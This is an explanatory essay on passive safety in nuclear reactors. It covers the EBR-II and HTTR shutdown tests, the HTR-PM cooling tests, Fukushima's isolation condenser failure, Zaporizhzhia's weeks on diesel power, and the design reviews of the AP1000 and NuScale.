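The ratio *P/F* determines how much the sodium heats up in the core. Planchon and colleagues found that at least 85 per cent of EBR-II's feedback between zero and full power followed this ratio, and the rest followed power alone. So *A/B* is at most 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, and as the power approaches zero, *P/F* approaches 1.18. The sodium normally entered at 371 °C and left at 473 °C, a rise of 102 degrees. After the test the rise should settle near 120 degrees, leaving the outlet only about 18 degrees hotter than normal.

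If half of the feedback had instead followed power alone, *A/B* would have been 1, and the sodium would have ended up heating by twice the normal amount, about 204 degrees. Oxide fuel raises *A/B* because it runs much hotter than its coolant, so the EBR-II result does not apply to every sodium-cooled reactor.

Engineers at the Fast Flux Test Facility, an oxide-fuelled reactor in Washington State, added nine gas expansion modules to help it shut down safely if the pumps failed. These modules are tubes of trapped gas. When the pumps lose pressure, the gas expands and pushes sodium down out of the tubes, so more neutrons escape from the core. The engineers then blocked the normal scram and turned off the main pumps at half power, 200 megawatts, and the reactor shut itself down.

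### Losing the heat sink

The second test of 3 April 1986 also began at full power. This time the main pumps kept running and the operators stopped the second loop, so heat could no longer leave the tank by its normal route. They reversed the voltage on that loop's pump to cancel any natural circulation, and held shut the shutdown coolers' air dampers, which normally open when the sodium pool gets too hot.

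The sodium entering the core now grew steadily warmer. The steel grid that supports the fuel expanded, and so did other parts of the core, and the power fell. A short calculation gives the temperature at which fission should stop. Going from zero to full power uses up a certain amount of reactivity, which Planchon and colleagues call the power reactivity decrement. In EBR-II it was $0.30. (A dollar of reactivity is the amount at which a chain reaction can grow without waiting for the neutrons that fission products release late. Thirty cents is roughly 200 pcm here.) As the power drops to zero, the core gets this reactivity back, so the warmer sodium has to cancel it. Each degree Fahrenheit at the inlet takes away $0.004, which gives

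ΔT = 0.30 / 0.004 = 75 °F ≈ 42 °C

Chang and colleagues report that fission approached zero when the inlet was 45 °C above its starting temperature. The original paper wrongly converts $0.004 per °F to $0.0022 per °C, which would give a rise of 136 °C. The correct conversion is $0.0072 per °C, and Chang and colleagues use about $0.007.

This event was much gentler than the loss of flow. The temperature at the top of the core fell from its full-power value without first peaking, and the staff could leave the normal scrams switched on.

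But after fission stopped, decay heat stayed in the pool because the dampers were shut. The sodium absorbs roughly 370 megajoules for each degree it warms. By the Way-Wigner formula, a 60-megawatt reactor that has run for a year still produces about 0.6 megawatts of heat one hour after shutdown, enough to warm the pool by about 6 °C per hour if no heat escapes. The operators therefore had many hours, but a person or a device would eventually have had to open the dampers. Because the dampers were shut, the test could not show how well the coolers worked.

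### Stored energy and other hidden conditions

The passive response in test 45 relied on a good deal of equipment. Each main pump at EBR-II got its electricity from a motor-generator set, in which a motor turns a generator. When the supply fails, the heavy rotors keep spinning for a while, so the generator can keep powering the pump. To use this energy, the staff had to upgrade the controls so that the generator and pump stayed connected as both slowed down, which gave a coastdown of about 95 seconds. Planchon and colleagues say the tests could not have gone ahead with the old controllers.

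At low power, the reactor did not need the rotors to keep turning the pumps. In the computer model, feedback alone kept temperatures within limits after a rapid loss of flow. At high power it did not, and the reactor would need a scram. So at full power, EBR-II could safely lose outside electricity without using its control rods only if the rotors kept turning the pumps for a minute and a half. The rotors could not do this if a pump seized.

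The IAEA's definition of a passive system allows stored energy like that in the rotors, as it does the spring in a fail-closed valve. The spring stores its energy for as long as the valve is open and pushes directly on the part that has to move, whereas the rotors' energy passes through an electrical connection that has to survive the event that cut the power. A safety case has to cover that connection, even though people wouldn't usually think of it as a safety system in everyday operation.

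The team also had several other safeguards in case feedback failed to protect the reactor. An auxiliary pump, which pushes the sodium magnetically and has no moving parts, ran on a battery of limited capacity during test 45. The team installed a special scram that would act if instruments in one fuel assembly read too high. A separate computer compared the speed of the pumps with the planned curve and would have dropped a control rod if they had slowed too fast. None of these scrams had to act, so they do not weaken the finding that feedback shut the reactor down.

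The control rods posed a more serious risk. Planchon and colleagues calculated that a rod moving out of the core during a loss-of-flow test could easily overpower the feedback and cause unacceptable temperatures. The normal trips would not have prevented this, because a withdrawal that starts at low power and low flow can overheat the core before they react. The staff therefore switched off the motors that move the rods but left the rods free to drop in a scram. This ruled out the one fault that could have defeated the feedback, so the result holds for a reactor that loses cooling but not for one that also gains reactivity.

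Chang and colleagues wanted to close this gap by relying less on the rods. If operators controlled power through the flow and temperature of the sodium, the rods would need to hold less reactivity and a runaway rod could do less harm. The same equation shows the drawback. In their figures the power reactivity decrement is $0.275 and the inlet coefficient about $0.007 per °C, so sodium that arrives 10 degrees too cold would raise the power by about

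0.07 / 0.275 ≈ 25 per cent

at constant flow. The worst controller failure they found was one that sent the second loop's pump to full speed, which overcools the tank. At low power and flow, it could overheat the core if a temperature scram failed too, though they judged this very unlikely and slow enough for operators to step in.

The published claims became more modest, and the later wording fits the evidence better. The 1987 conference paper concluded that such reactors "can be extraordinarily and inherently safe". In the abstract of the journal version, Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1988) wrote that the tests demonstrated "some of the inherent safety features of a liquid-metal reactor".

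### Gas-cooled reactors, from AVR to the HTR-PM

Small pebble-bed reactors had passed loss-of-cooling tests long before 2023. The German AVR, which produced 46 megawatts of heat and ran from 1967 to 1988, was used for successful loss-of-coolant experiments, according to *Pebble bed pebble motion* (2011). In China, the 10-megawatt HTR-10 shut itself down after its operators stopped the helium circulator, and stayed shut down until the test ended. These tests could not show whether a much larger core would cool itself.

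Each of the HTR-PM plant's two reactors underwent a power-loss test, one on 13 August and the other on 1 September 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation*. GRS reports that the operators switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blowers and feedwater pumps, and isolated the steam generators. Heat could then leave only through the vessel wall. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the nuclear reaction and the temperatures were stable after about 35 hours, with no deterioration of the fuel.

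Each reactor was running at 200 megawatts of heat, below its rating of 250, though some press accounts said the reactors were at full power. The figures are easy to confuse because the whole plant produces roughly 200 megawatts of electricity. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, for example, gives 200 megawatts as the thermal rating of each reactor. Dalton (2024), in *Critical Cooling Test On Shidao Bay-1 Nuclear Plant A Success, Says Researchers*, calls the event a "full-scale demonstration", which is accurate for the reactor's size but not for its power.

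Running at four-fifths of full power made the tests somewhat less demanding, because decay heat falls in proportion to power. The rough estimate of a 420 K temperature difference between the centre and edge of the core 20 hours after shutdown becomes about 340 K. The reactors were also new, as the plant did not enter commercial operation until that December. Twenty hours after shutdown, a reactor that has run at steady power for a month gives off about a quarter less heat than one that has run for a year. The tests probably still left a comfortable margin, but the case for the HTR-PM's safety after a long run at full power still depends on calculation.

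According to GRS, the loss of the blowers and steam generators triggered a scram, and the shutdown rods went in to stop the chain reaction. Temperature feedback helped, but a test with the rods inserted cannot show that feedback alone would have been enough. Other press accounts missed the role of the rods. Nuclear Engineering International, for example, wrote that the reactors moderated their own nuclear reactions. GRS describes the test's aim more narrowly, as confirming that the plant could remove its decay heat passively.

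The operators also kept control of the helium pressure to protect equipment. Pressurized helium still circulates by convection and spreads heat around the core, but it would escape through a broken pipe. GRS says simple calculations show that passive cooling would be sufficient in that case too, but the tests did not check this. Both tests took place in warm weather, so they also did not address the winter freezing that Xu and colleagues warned about.

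### A full-power test with the rods held out

A Japanese experiment on a smaller reactor covered what the HTR-PM tests left out. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's (JAEA) HTTR is a 30-megawatt gas-cooled reactor whose fuel sits in graphite blocks instead of pebbles. JAEA lists three tests. In 2010 operators stopped all the gas circulators at 30 per cent power. In 2022 they did so again and also switched off the system that cools the vessel from outside. On 27 March 2024 they stopped the circulators at full power, with the vessel cooling still on, and deliberately kept the control rods from going in.

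JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that in the full-power test, reactor power fell to nearly zero within 15 minutes. Over the following hours the core cooled, and xenon, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, decayed away. Both changes added reactivity, and the chain reaction restarted about 14 hours after the test began. Power settled at about 1.2 per cent of full power, or 360 kilowatts, with the fuel at about 800 °C, far below the design limit of 1,600 °C.

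The HTTR was therefore safe from overheating, but it had settled at a low power, where it made as much heat as it lost, instead of shutting down in the ordinary sense. Whether that balance lasts depends on the system that carries heat away from the vessel, which in the HTTR uses pumped water. The 2022 test was run without that cooling, but it started from only 9 megawatts. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of forced coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027* lists three completed tests, none of which was run from full power without vessel cooling.

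The HTTR tests show that a gas-cooled core can hold down its own power without inserting control rods, and the HTR-PM tests show that a commercial-size core can shed its decay heat through the vessel wall. Neither plant has run a test that combined full power, no control rod insertion and no powered cooling.

### New reactors in 2025 and 2026

Several small American reactors started up or came close to it in 2026, but none has yet matched these tests. Antares's Mark-0 reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 4 June 2026. According to New Atlas, it ran at the lowest power that can sustain the reaction and produced no significant heat. At that power, a reactor makes almost no decay heat, so starting it cannot test the cooling. Westinghouse ran a similar zero-power experiment for its eVinci design, in which gravity or springs turn the control drums to their "off" position when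 power fails. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the experiment did not use the full-scale core. Deployable Energy's Unity reactor went critical with a full-scale core, but the American Nuclear Society's *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* lists inherent safety and full-power operation among the tests still to come.

The Kaleidos is a gas-cooled reactor that produces about 3 megawatts of heat and fits in a shipping container. The US Department of Energy cleared it for startup on 4 December 2026, according to Joule Post's *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab* (2026). Its maker, Radiant, plans to finish the test campaign with at least 150 hours at full power without operator intervention. This will test whether the reactor can run unattended, not whether it stays safe when it loses power. Cooling it after shutdown should be fairly easy,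 because an hour after a 150-hour run it would give off only about 23 kilowatts of heat.

MARVEL, another small reactor in Idaho, has no main coolant pumps that could fail. Its coolant circulates by natural convection even in normal operation. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory first tested this in a full replica of the cooling loop. gHale reported in *Safety Checks Approved for MARVEL Reactor* (2026) that the reactor itself should go critical in December 2026.

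For large water-cooled plants, engineers test the parts separately. The hot tests at Haiyang 3, an AP1000-type plant in China, included letting the main pumps coast down, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot tests completed at third Haiyang unit*. These tests took place before fuel loading, so there was no decay heat to remove. Argonne has spent more than a decade using a dedicated facility to measure how air and water carry heat away by natural convection, so that designers can check their computer models. In November 2026 the French regulator ASNR opened a facility to study how reliable passive systems are, according to World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026).

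### What a planned test can establish

Planchon and colleagues cut the cooling of a real reactor at full power, and the results roughly matched the predictions they published. This was a good answer to critics of inherent safety, who had argued that nobody could prove it directly because the test might wreck the reactor. A successful test also rules out any fault in the physics large enough to show up under those conditions.

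A handful of tests can't show much about how often a system will fail. A passive cooling system that failed half the time would still work twice in a row a quarter of the time. The two HTR-PM tests are persuasive because the heat follows well-understood routes, and the number of successes adds almost nothing. The tests cannot rule out a rare fault, such as a blocked pipe or a valve left shut.

The computer models used to extend test results to other accidents also have limits. Researchers in several countries later tried to reproduce test 45 with their own models. *Analysis of the EBR-II SHRT-45R Unprotected Loss of Flow Experiment* got the main properties of the chain reaction right to within about 1 per cent but consistently overestimated the outlet temperature, and the differences had no easy explanation. This error was on the safe side, but a designer who applies such a model to a different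 reactor cannot assume that its errors will also be on the safe side.

A planned test is also less severe than an accident because staff can prepare for it. The EBR-II staff knew the state of the plant, walked through the procedures beforehand and had an independent scram ready. This care is necessary because a test can cause an accident. Twenty-three days after the Idaho tests, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine, coasting down after losing its steam, could power the pumps until the diesel generators started. They had disabled safety systems and let the reactor drift into an unstable condition, and it exploded. Like the Idaho tests, this one concerned stored energy, but the Soviet reactor could gain reactivity as its water boiled.

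Planchon and colleagues suggested that each new plant could be checked more safely by measuring its response to small changes in flow and inlet temperature, without cutting the power. At EBR-II, these measurements had reliably predicted the results of the full-power tests. The staff repeated them just before the final tests to check that the feedback in the actual core still agreed with their model. Other operators could do the same whenever they change the fuel.

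## What the Fukushima accident showed about cooling that needs power

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off nearly all power to Fukushima Daiichi, a plant of six boiling-water reactors that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran on Japan's Pacific coast. Fission had already stopped, as it had in the power-loss tests at the HTR-PM. Three cores still melted over the next few days, because the systems for removing their decay heat needed electricity to run, or at least to operate their valves.

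### How the plant lost its power

When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and the other three were shut down for maintenance. The three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed. The shaking brought down a transmission tower and damaged a substation, which disconnected the plant from the grid, but the diesel generators started within about a minute. According to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), decay heat removal was working normally when the tsunami began to arrive, about 41 minutes after the earthquake.

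The largest wave, about 15 metres high, came over a 10-metre sea wall at about 15:36. Within five minutes, Units 1 to 5 had lost the alternating current (AC) that ran their large pumps. Units 1, 2 and 4 soon also lost the direct current (DC) that batteries supplied to gauges, control circuits and some valves.

The plant had 13 diesel generators, so it could easily have coped with the breakdown of one. *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017), a report by a Science Council of Japan working group, explains how this redundancy failed in a single flood. Ten generators relied on seawater for cooling, and none could run afterwards. Three were air-cooled and still worked, but the flood had ruined the switchgear that two of them fed. Only the third, at Unit 6, could deliver power. By the next morning workers had connected it to Unit 5 as well, and neither reactor melted.

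### A cooler without pumps

Unit 1, the oldest reactor, had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that could in principle have coped with the loss of the reactor's pumps. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A* describes it as a set of large heat exchangers above the reactor vessel. Steam rises into tubes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back down to the reactor, while the water in the tank slowly boils away into the open air. Like NuScale's condensers, it needs no pump. The Science Council's working group says it could run for about eight hours without AC power or extra water.

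The two condensers, A and B, each had four motor-operated valves, two on the pipe that brought steam in and two on the pipe that took water back. One valve of each pair was inside the containment and ran on AC power, and the other was outside and ran on DC. In standby, only valve 3, on the return pipe, was closed, and opening it started the cooling.

Both condensers started automatically at 14:52 and cooled the reactor quickly. TEPCO's manual limited cooling to 55 °C per hour to avoid straining the hot steel, so the operators stopped both at 15:03. They then used only condenser A, opening valve 3A at 15:17, 15:24 and 15:32 for about two minutes each time. They closed it for the third time at 15:34, about three minutes before the power failed.

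### Why a power cut closed the valves

The condenser's pipes carried reactor steam out through the containment wall. If one broke outside, steam and radioactive material could escape, so each condenser had a circuit to detect a break. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2014) explains that sensors compared the pressure on the inner and outer sides of a bend in the pipe. A direct current flowed as long as the pipe was intact, and a break interrupted it. When the current stopped, the control logic ordered all four of that condenser's valves to close.

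With this arrangement, a broken pipe would not go unnoticed because the circuit had lost power. But the logic could not distinguish a broken pipe from a loss of battery power, so it shut the condenser off in either case.

When the detection circuit lost power, it signalled the valves to close. Japanese investigators called this a fail-safe function, but only part of it met the IAEA's stricter definition. The motor-operated valves stayed in whatever position they were in if they lost power. Because they took up to 20 or 30 seconds to close, they could close only if the detection circuit lost power while the motors still had it.

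An investigation commission of Japan's parliament, the National Diet, thought DC power could not have failed before AC power, because AC power also charges the batteries and would have kept the DC supply going. The Nuclear Regulation Authority answered that water in a DC panel can cut off the DC supply while the AC supply still works. The detection circuit was powered from a panel in a basement that flooded, while the circuit that relayed the signal to close the valves was powered from a panel one floor up, in a room that stayed dry.

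The regulator pieced together the positions of the valves from recorded data, control-room lamps and visits to the site:

| Valves | Location | Motor supply | Just before the power failed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, 4A | Inside containment | AC | Open | Unknown |
| 2A | Outside | DC | Open | Closed |
| 3A | Outside | DC | Closed by operators | Closed |
| 1B, 4B | Inside containment | AC | Open | Probably still open |
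| 2B | Outside | DC | Open | Closed |
| 3B | Outside | DC | Closed by operators | Closed |

The two valves whose positions are unknown matter most, because nobody could have reopened them without AC power. The National Research Council thinks they closed most of the way, and an analysis by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan supports that view. The Diet commission instead thought that hydrogen from the damaged fuel had blocked the condenser's tubes, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority could not rule that out. All these conclusions are inferences, and someone would have to enter the containment and look to settle the question.

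Condenser A's water tank was about 79 per cent full just before the blackout, and TEPCO found it 65 per cent full that October. The condenser therefore probably did a little cooling on the evening of the blackout, after the operators reopened valves 2A and 3A. The gauges are not very reliable, though, since the reading for condenser B went up over the same period.

### How long it took to notice

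The power failure also blacked out the gauges and valve lamps in the control room, and at first the operators assumed that the condenser was still working. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, notes that the reactor building also had mechanical pressure gauges that needed no electricity. Somebody had to walk into the dark building to read them, and by 21:51 the radiation inside was too high for anyone to enter.

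Some DC power came back at about 18:00, and the control-room lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. Valve 2A should have been open, so the operators suspected that all the valves had closed. At 18:18 they opened 2A and 3A, heard steam and saw a plume, and told the plant's emergency centre that the condenser was working. At 18:25 they closed 3A again, for reasons that remain unclear, and did not tell the centre. By about 18:30 they were convinced that the condenser had failed.

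TEPCO told the working group that it tested the condenser's valves one at a time so that no steam would flow through it, so operators could not learn from the tests what a working condenser looked or sounded like. The company also had no manual or training for losing AC and DC power together.

Staff at the emergency centre did not realise until 23:50 that the condenser was not working. One reason was a gauge reading at 21:19 that showed the water 200 millimetres above the top of the fuel, when the fuel was probably already uncovered. By 23:50 the power had been out for more than eight hours, so even a condenser that had worked throughout would have been about to run out of water. Japanese safety analysts calculated that core damage began at about 18:00.

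The delay also held up the backup, a diesel-driven fire pump. Workers had it ready to inject water by 20:50, but the pressure in the reactor was far too high for it. The Nuclear Regulation Authority concludes that Unit 1's spring-loaded safety valves worked properly without power, opening when the pressure rose and closing when it fell. They protected the vessel from bursting but kept the pressure at about 7 megapascals, more than ten times what a similar pump at Unit 3 could deliver.

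To lower the pressure, the operators had to open relief valves from the control room, which required batteries. They asked the emergency centre for some, but its staff did not act on the request for several hours, possibly because they still believed that the condenser was working. The pressure eventually fell without the operators' help, probably because the overheated reactor had started to leak. Workers began injecting water between 04:00 and 06:00 on 12 March, too late to save the core. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the reactor building that afternoon.

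### The pump that nobody could stop

Unit 2 had a different cooling system. Steam from the reactor drives a turbine, which powers a pump that pushes water back into the reactor. The system needs no AC power, but its valves and controls need DC power. Its isolation valves stay in their current position if they lose power, so when the power failed they stayed open and the pump kept running. It ran uncontrolled for almost three days, until about 13:25 on 14 March.

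Unit 2 kept its cooling because of when the power failed. The pump had stopped automatically at 15:28 because there was too much water in the reactor. An operator restarted it at 15:39, and the last of the unit's power failed at 15:41. If the power had failed three minutes earlier, the same valves would have left Unit 2 with no cooling.

Operators also helped to keep the pump running. At about 04:00 on 12 March, they noticed that its water tank was running low and switched it to the suppression pool, a large body of water in the containment that also took the turbine's exhaust steam. The pool had no cooling of its own, so it grew hotter until the pressure difference was too small to drive the turbine. TEPCO thinks that seawater left by the tsunami in the room around the pool carried away some of the heat, which would have helped the pump to last so long.

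For the first few hours, the emergency centre wrongly thought that Unit 2 was in more serious trouble than Unit 1, because it could get no information about Unit 2's pump. At about 22:00, workers went into the building and found that the water in Unit 2 was 3.4 metres above the fuel.

Almost three days should have been enough to arrange other cooling, but explosions at the neighbouring reactors kept undoing the work. Workers restored part of Unit 2's electrical supply at 15:30 on 12 March, and the explosion at Unit 1 knocked it out again six minutes later. On 14 March an explosion at Unit 3 damaged the line that was ready to inject seawater. It also shut the valve for venting Unit 2's containment, which needed compressed air and electricity to open. After the pump stopped, staff debated whether to lower the reactor's pressure or vent the containment first. They got water into the reactor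 that evening, but the fire engine soon ran out of fuel, and the core melted overnight.

Unit 3 kept its batteries, so its operators could watch and control a similar pump and a larger one that took over from it. They shut down the larger pump at about 02:45 on 13 March because they feared damage to its turbine, and then could not open the relief valves to let in water from the fire pump. So Unit 3 lost its cooling about a day and a half before Unit 2, where nobody could control the pump.

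### Would fail-as-is valves have saved Unit 1?

The Science Council's working group thinks that with valves like Unit 2's, Unit 1's condenser would have kept working for about eight hours after the tsunami, delaying the meltdown. The delay might have been longer than eight hours, because the water in the reactor would have boiled away more slowly afterwards. By the Way-Wigner formula, the fuel's heat output would have fallen from about 14 megawatts to 8 in that time.

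An appendix to the same report weakens this argument. The operators had closed valve 3A at 15:34, so the condenser was already off when the power failed, and it would have stayed off even if the valves had not moved. Valve 3A was open for only about six of the 17 minutes between 15:17 and 15:34, so if the power had failed during that period, the condenser would more likely than not have been off.

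Fail-as-is valves, which stay in position when they lose power, would mainly have made the repair easier. Valves 1A, 2A and 4A would have stayed open, so the operators could have restarted the cooling by opening 3A, which was outside the containment and ran on DC power. They would still have had to find a battery and use it to open 3A before about 18:00, when the core damage probably began.

Condenser B may have been in nearly this condition. Its two inner valves were probably open, so according to the Atomic Energy Society analysis, operators might have been able to start it by using a portable battery to open valves 2B and 3B. They had no way of knowing this at the time.

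### Why closing was still a reasonable choice

If a condenser pipe breaks outside the containment, steam escapes at once, carrying away the reactor's water and some radioactive material, while losing the condenser causes damage over hours. When a signal could mean either problem, it makes sense to close the valves first and reopen them if the pipe is intact. TEPCO also did not count the condenser among its emergency core cooling systems, because other systems could normally still cool the core after a pipe break.

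That reasoning fails when a total loss of power triggers the signal, because closing the valves is a sound default only if someone can reopen them. In a total blackout, the other cooling systems stop working, which leaves only the condenser, and its inner valves can't be reopened without power.

If the valves had been designed to stay open, and the earthquake had broken a pipe before the tsunami cut the power, Unit 1 would have had an open path from the reactor to the outside and no remote means of closing it. The Diet commission suspected that the shaking had caused a small leak, although the Nuclear Regulation Authority found no sign of one in the plant's data. Neither an open nor a closed valve would have been safe against both a broken pipe and a loss of cooling. Unit 2's vent valve involved a similar trade-off, because closing it kept radioactive gas in but let the pressure rise. The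 containment eventually leaked and released a large amount of radioactive material.

A better design would have let operators reopen the valves without power, or check whether the pipe was really broken. Japan's rules gave TEPCO little reason to provide either. A 1977 guideline required plants to withstand a total loss of power only for a "short time", which regulators took to mean 30 minutes or less. In 2006 and 2008, American regulators told their Japanese counterparts about measures for long blackouts, but according to the working group, the Japanese agency did not pass them on to power companies.

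### A month on diesel generators at Zaporizhzhia

Powered cooling can last for a month on generators, as it did at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have held since March 2022. The plant had ten power lines before the war, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. On 23 September 2025 it lost the only one it still had, and its diesel generators started. The line came back on 23 October, after repairs under a local ceasefire negotiated by the IAEA. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said the plant had gone "exactly one month" without off-site power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP*. It was the plant's tenth complete loss of off-site power during the war and the longest up to then.

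The diesel generators cooled six reactors and their spent fuel for the whole month, so a system that needs power can still be reliable. But their fuel had to come through a war zone. The plant had enough for a little over ten days and relied on regular deliveries to maintain that reserve, according to The Moscow Times' *No Immediate Danger at Ukraine Nuclear Plant After Power Loss* (2025).

Zaporizhzhia also had an advantage over Fukushima because its reactors had been shut down for more than three years. By a rough calculation, each was giving off at most a few hundred kilowatts of heat, about a hundredth of what it gave off an hour after shutdown. In a complete blackout, the staff would probably have had days to restore cooling, whereas the core of Fukushima's Unit 1 began to fail within about two and a half hours. But the IAEA warned that the fuel could still melt if all power failed and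 nobody restored it in time (UN News, 2025).

The plant has since lost off-site power many more times. In late August 2026 it again had only ten days' worth of diesel on site, and its off-site store had received no delivery for about six months, according to CNA's *Ukraine's nuclear plant has lost power supply* (2026). By 1 September the generators had been running for more than 11 days. In late November the plant was relying on the generators for the 28th time since the war began, and the IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire for repairs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

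## What reliability studies and licensing reviews found in passive reactors

Designers of passive reactors want to end the dependence on batteries and diesel fuel that proved disastrous at Fukushima. Reviewers have examined several of these designs closely, and most of the faults they found involved water, heat or radioactive material not going where the designers had calculated.

### How natural circulation can fail

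In a cooling loop without a pump, water moves because the cold side weighs more than the hot side. The pressure that drives it is

Δp = (ρ<sub>cold</sub> − ρ<sub>hot</sub>) · g · H

where ρ is the density of the water, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *H* is the height of the loop. If the two sides are 10 metres high and differ in density by 50 kilograms per cubic metre, the driving pressure is about 5 kilopascals. A main pump in a large pressurized-water reactor supplies roughly 600.

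The flow partly corrects itself. If friction slows the water, each kilogram picks up more heat on its way through the core, becomes lighter and rises more strongly. Let *W* be the flow, *Q* the heat and *R* the resistance of the pipes. Friction uses up a pressure of *RW*², while the driving pressure is proportional to the temperature rise, and so to *Q/W*. Setting the two equal gives

W ∝ (Q/R)<sup>1/3</sup>

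Doubling the resistance therefore cuts the flow by only 21 per cent and increases the temperature rise by 26 per cent.

Gas can do more harm than friction because a pocket of it at the top of the loop can break the water column and stop the flow entirely. Where steam must condense, gas collects against the cold surface and keeps the steam away, as some investigators suspect hydrogen did in the condenser at Fukushima. Designers can also misjudge how well a surface transfers heat. If the true heat-transfer coefficient is half the assumed one, the surface needs twice the temperature difference to transfer the same heat.

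### Counting the runs that miss the limit

Engineers can use decades of service records to estimate how often pumps fail. They have no comparable record for natural circulation in an accident, so they estimate its reliability with computer models. *A Review* (Nayak, Chandrakar and Vinod, 2014) lists three methods: REPAS, RMPS and APSRA.

The analysts first define failure, for instance as fuel cladding exceeding a certain temperature. They list the uncertain inputs, such as friction, heat transfer and the amount of gas in the loop, and give each a range of likely values. Then they draw a random value for every input, run the thermal model, and repeat. If 3 runs in 1,000 exceed the limit, the estimated chance of failure is 0.3 per cent.

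Showing that failure is very rare takes many simulation runs. If none of *n* runs fails, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the chance is below 5 per cent takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A detailed simulation can take hours, so analysts often fit a faster approximation to a few hundred runs and sample from that, which adds some error.

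The ranges matter more than the number of runs, and often rest on expert judgement. APSRA, an Indian method, is meant to reduce the guesswork by tracing unusual conditions back to mechanical faults, such as a valve that sticks partly open. The developers of the various methods could not agree on what reliability means for a passive system. The IAEA set up a joint research project to compare their approaches and published the results in *Progress in Methodologies for the Assessment of Passive Safety System Reliability* (2014).

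Reliability studies haven't always found passive systems more reliable than active ones. In *The Impact of Uncertainties on the Performance of Passive Systems*, Pagani, Apostolakis and Hejzlar (2005) analysed a gas-cooled fast reactor that relied on natural circulation after a leak. They found that an active alternative could be more reliable under some conditions, because uncertainty about the physics meant the passive system could fail even if no part broke.

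However many runs the analysts make, they cannot find a fault that lies outside the ranges they chose. The AP1000 had one.

### The AP1000's missing water

As water boils in the tank around the AP1000's passive heat exchanger, steam condenses on the steel containment wall, and gutters return the condensate to the tank. Westinghouse assumed 90 per cent of it would come back. The company then built full-scale mock-ups and found the share was "much lower", according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2016) on two AP1000s planned for Levy County, Florida.

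Water that boils off and doesn't return to the tank matters because the heat exchanger's tubes remove less heat once the level drops below the top of them. The reactor's decay heat could boil about 1,700 tonnes in 72 hours. If 90 per cent returned, the tank would lose 170 tonnes. If only 70 per cent returned, a figure chosen for illustration, it would lose 510 tonnes, three times as much.

The NRC had certified the design in December 2011, and it was already under construction in Georgia, South Carolina and China. With the lower return rate, passive cooling could not meet its goal of cooling the reactor to 216 °C within 36 hours of an accident that involved no leak. In 2013 and 2014 Duke Energy, the applicant for the Florida plant, proposed adding gutters, downspouts and small dams, and blocking drain holes through which water had escaped in the tests. NRC staff accepted the change in May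 2016. The commissioners cleared the licences that October, though Duke never built the plant.

The review also changed how long the cooling was supposed to last. For years, the original design documents had said that the heat exchanger could work "indefinitely". NRC staff asked how the new condensate figures affected that claim, and Duke replaced it with a safety requirement of 72 hours and a design target of 14 days, which has less legal weight. McCree (2016), in *Staff Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing for Issuance of Combined Licenses*, points out that the rooftop water tank had always been sized for only 72 hours. The practical loss was therefore small.

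Cooling can continue after 72 hours, though less simply. Valves can open to depressurize the reactor and flood the lower containment, which is messier but can keep cooling the reactor for much longer. Continuing passive cooling through the heat exchanger instead depends on operators, who have to prevent those valves from opening unnecessarily, according to an application for the V.C. Summer plant that the NRC published as *South Carolina Electric & Gas Company and South Carolina Public Service Authority* (2016).

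Other AP1000 owners had to ask for the same exemption because the certified design still contained the old assumption. Westinghouse is now seeking an updated certification that reflects experience from the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In July 2026, the NRC removed a scheduling obstacle to the updated certification (Dalton, 2026, *US NRC Approves Exemption Request For Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification*).

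### Pure water in the NuScale module

NuScale's problem was with the boron in its coolant. When the coolant boils, the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into almost pure water. In a NuScale module, this water collects in the downcomer, the ring-shaped space where coolant sinks back toward the core. The fuel stays covered and cool, but if this water entered the core quickly, the chain reaction could restart fast enough to damage the fuel.

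In an early document, NuScale dismissed this danger, arguing that nothing could push a large volume of diluted water into the core. NRC reviewers countered that such water could build up in the containment and flow in through the recirculation valves. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the commissioners, pressed the issue in early 2020. On 27 February, more than three years after applying for certification, NuScale wrote an internal report on what had gone wrong, according to an NRC response to a staff dissent.

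To fix this, the company added holes to the riser, the chimney that carries hot water up from the core, so that boron-rich water could mix into the downcomer. It also changed the settings of some safety systems. Shanlai Lu, the NRC engineer who filed the dissent, argued in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation* (2020) that the changes helped before the emergency cooling valves opened but made no significant difference afterwards.

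In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), the committee agreed about the holes. Once the emergency valves open, the water level falls below the holes, and within a few hours the downcomer can have too little boron to prevent a chain reaction. Operators also had no instrument to show where the boron was. Nieh's reply, *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), records that the committee had earlier said it could not reach a final conclusion on safety until NuScale resolved the problem. In its July report, the committee nevertheless recommended certification and left the recovery procedures to whoever applied to build a plant.

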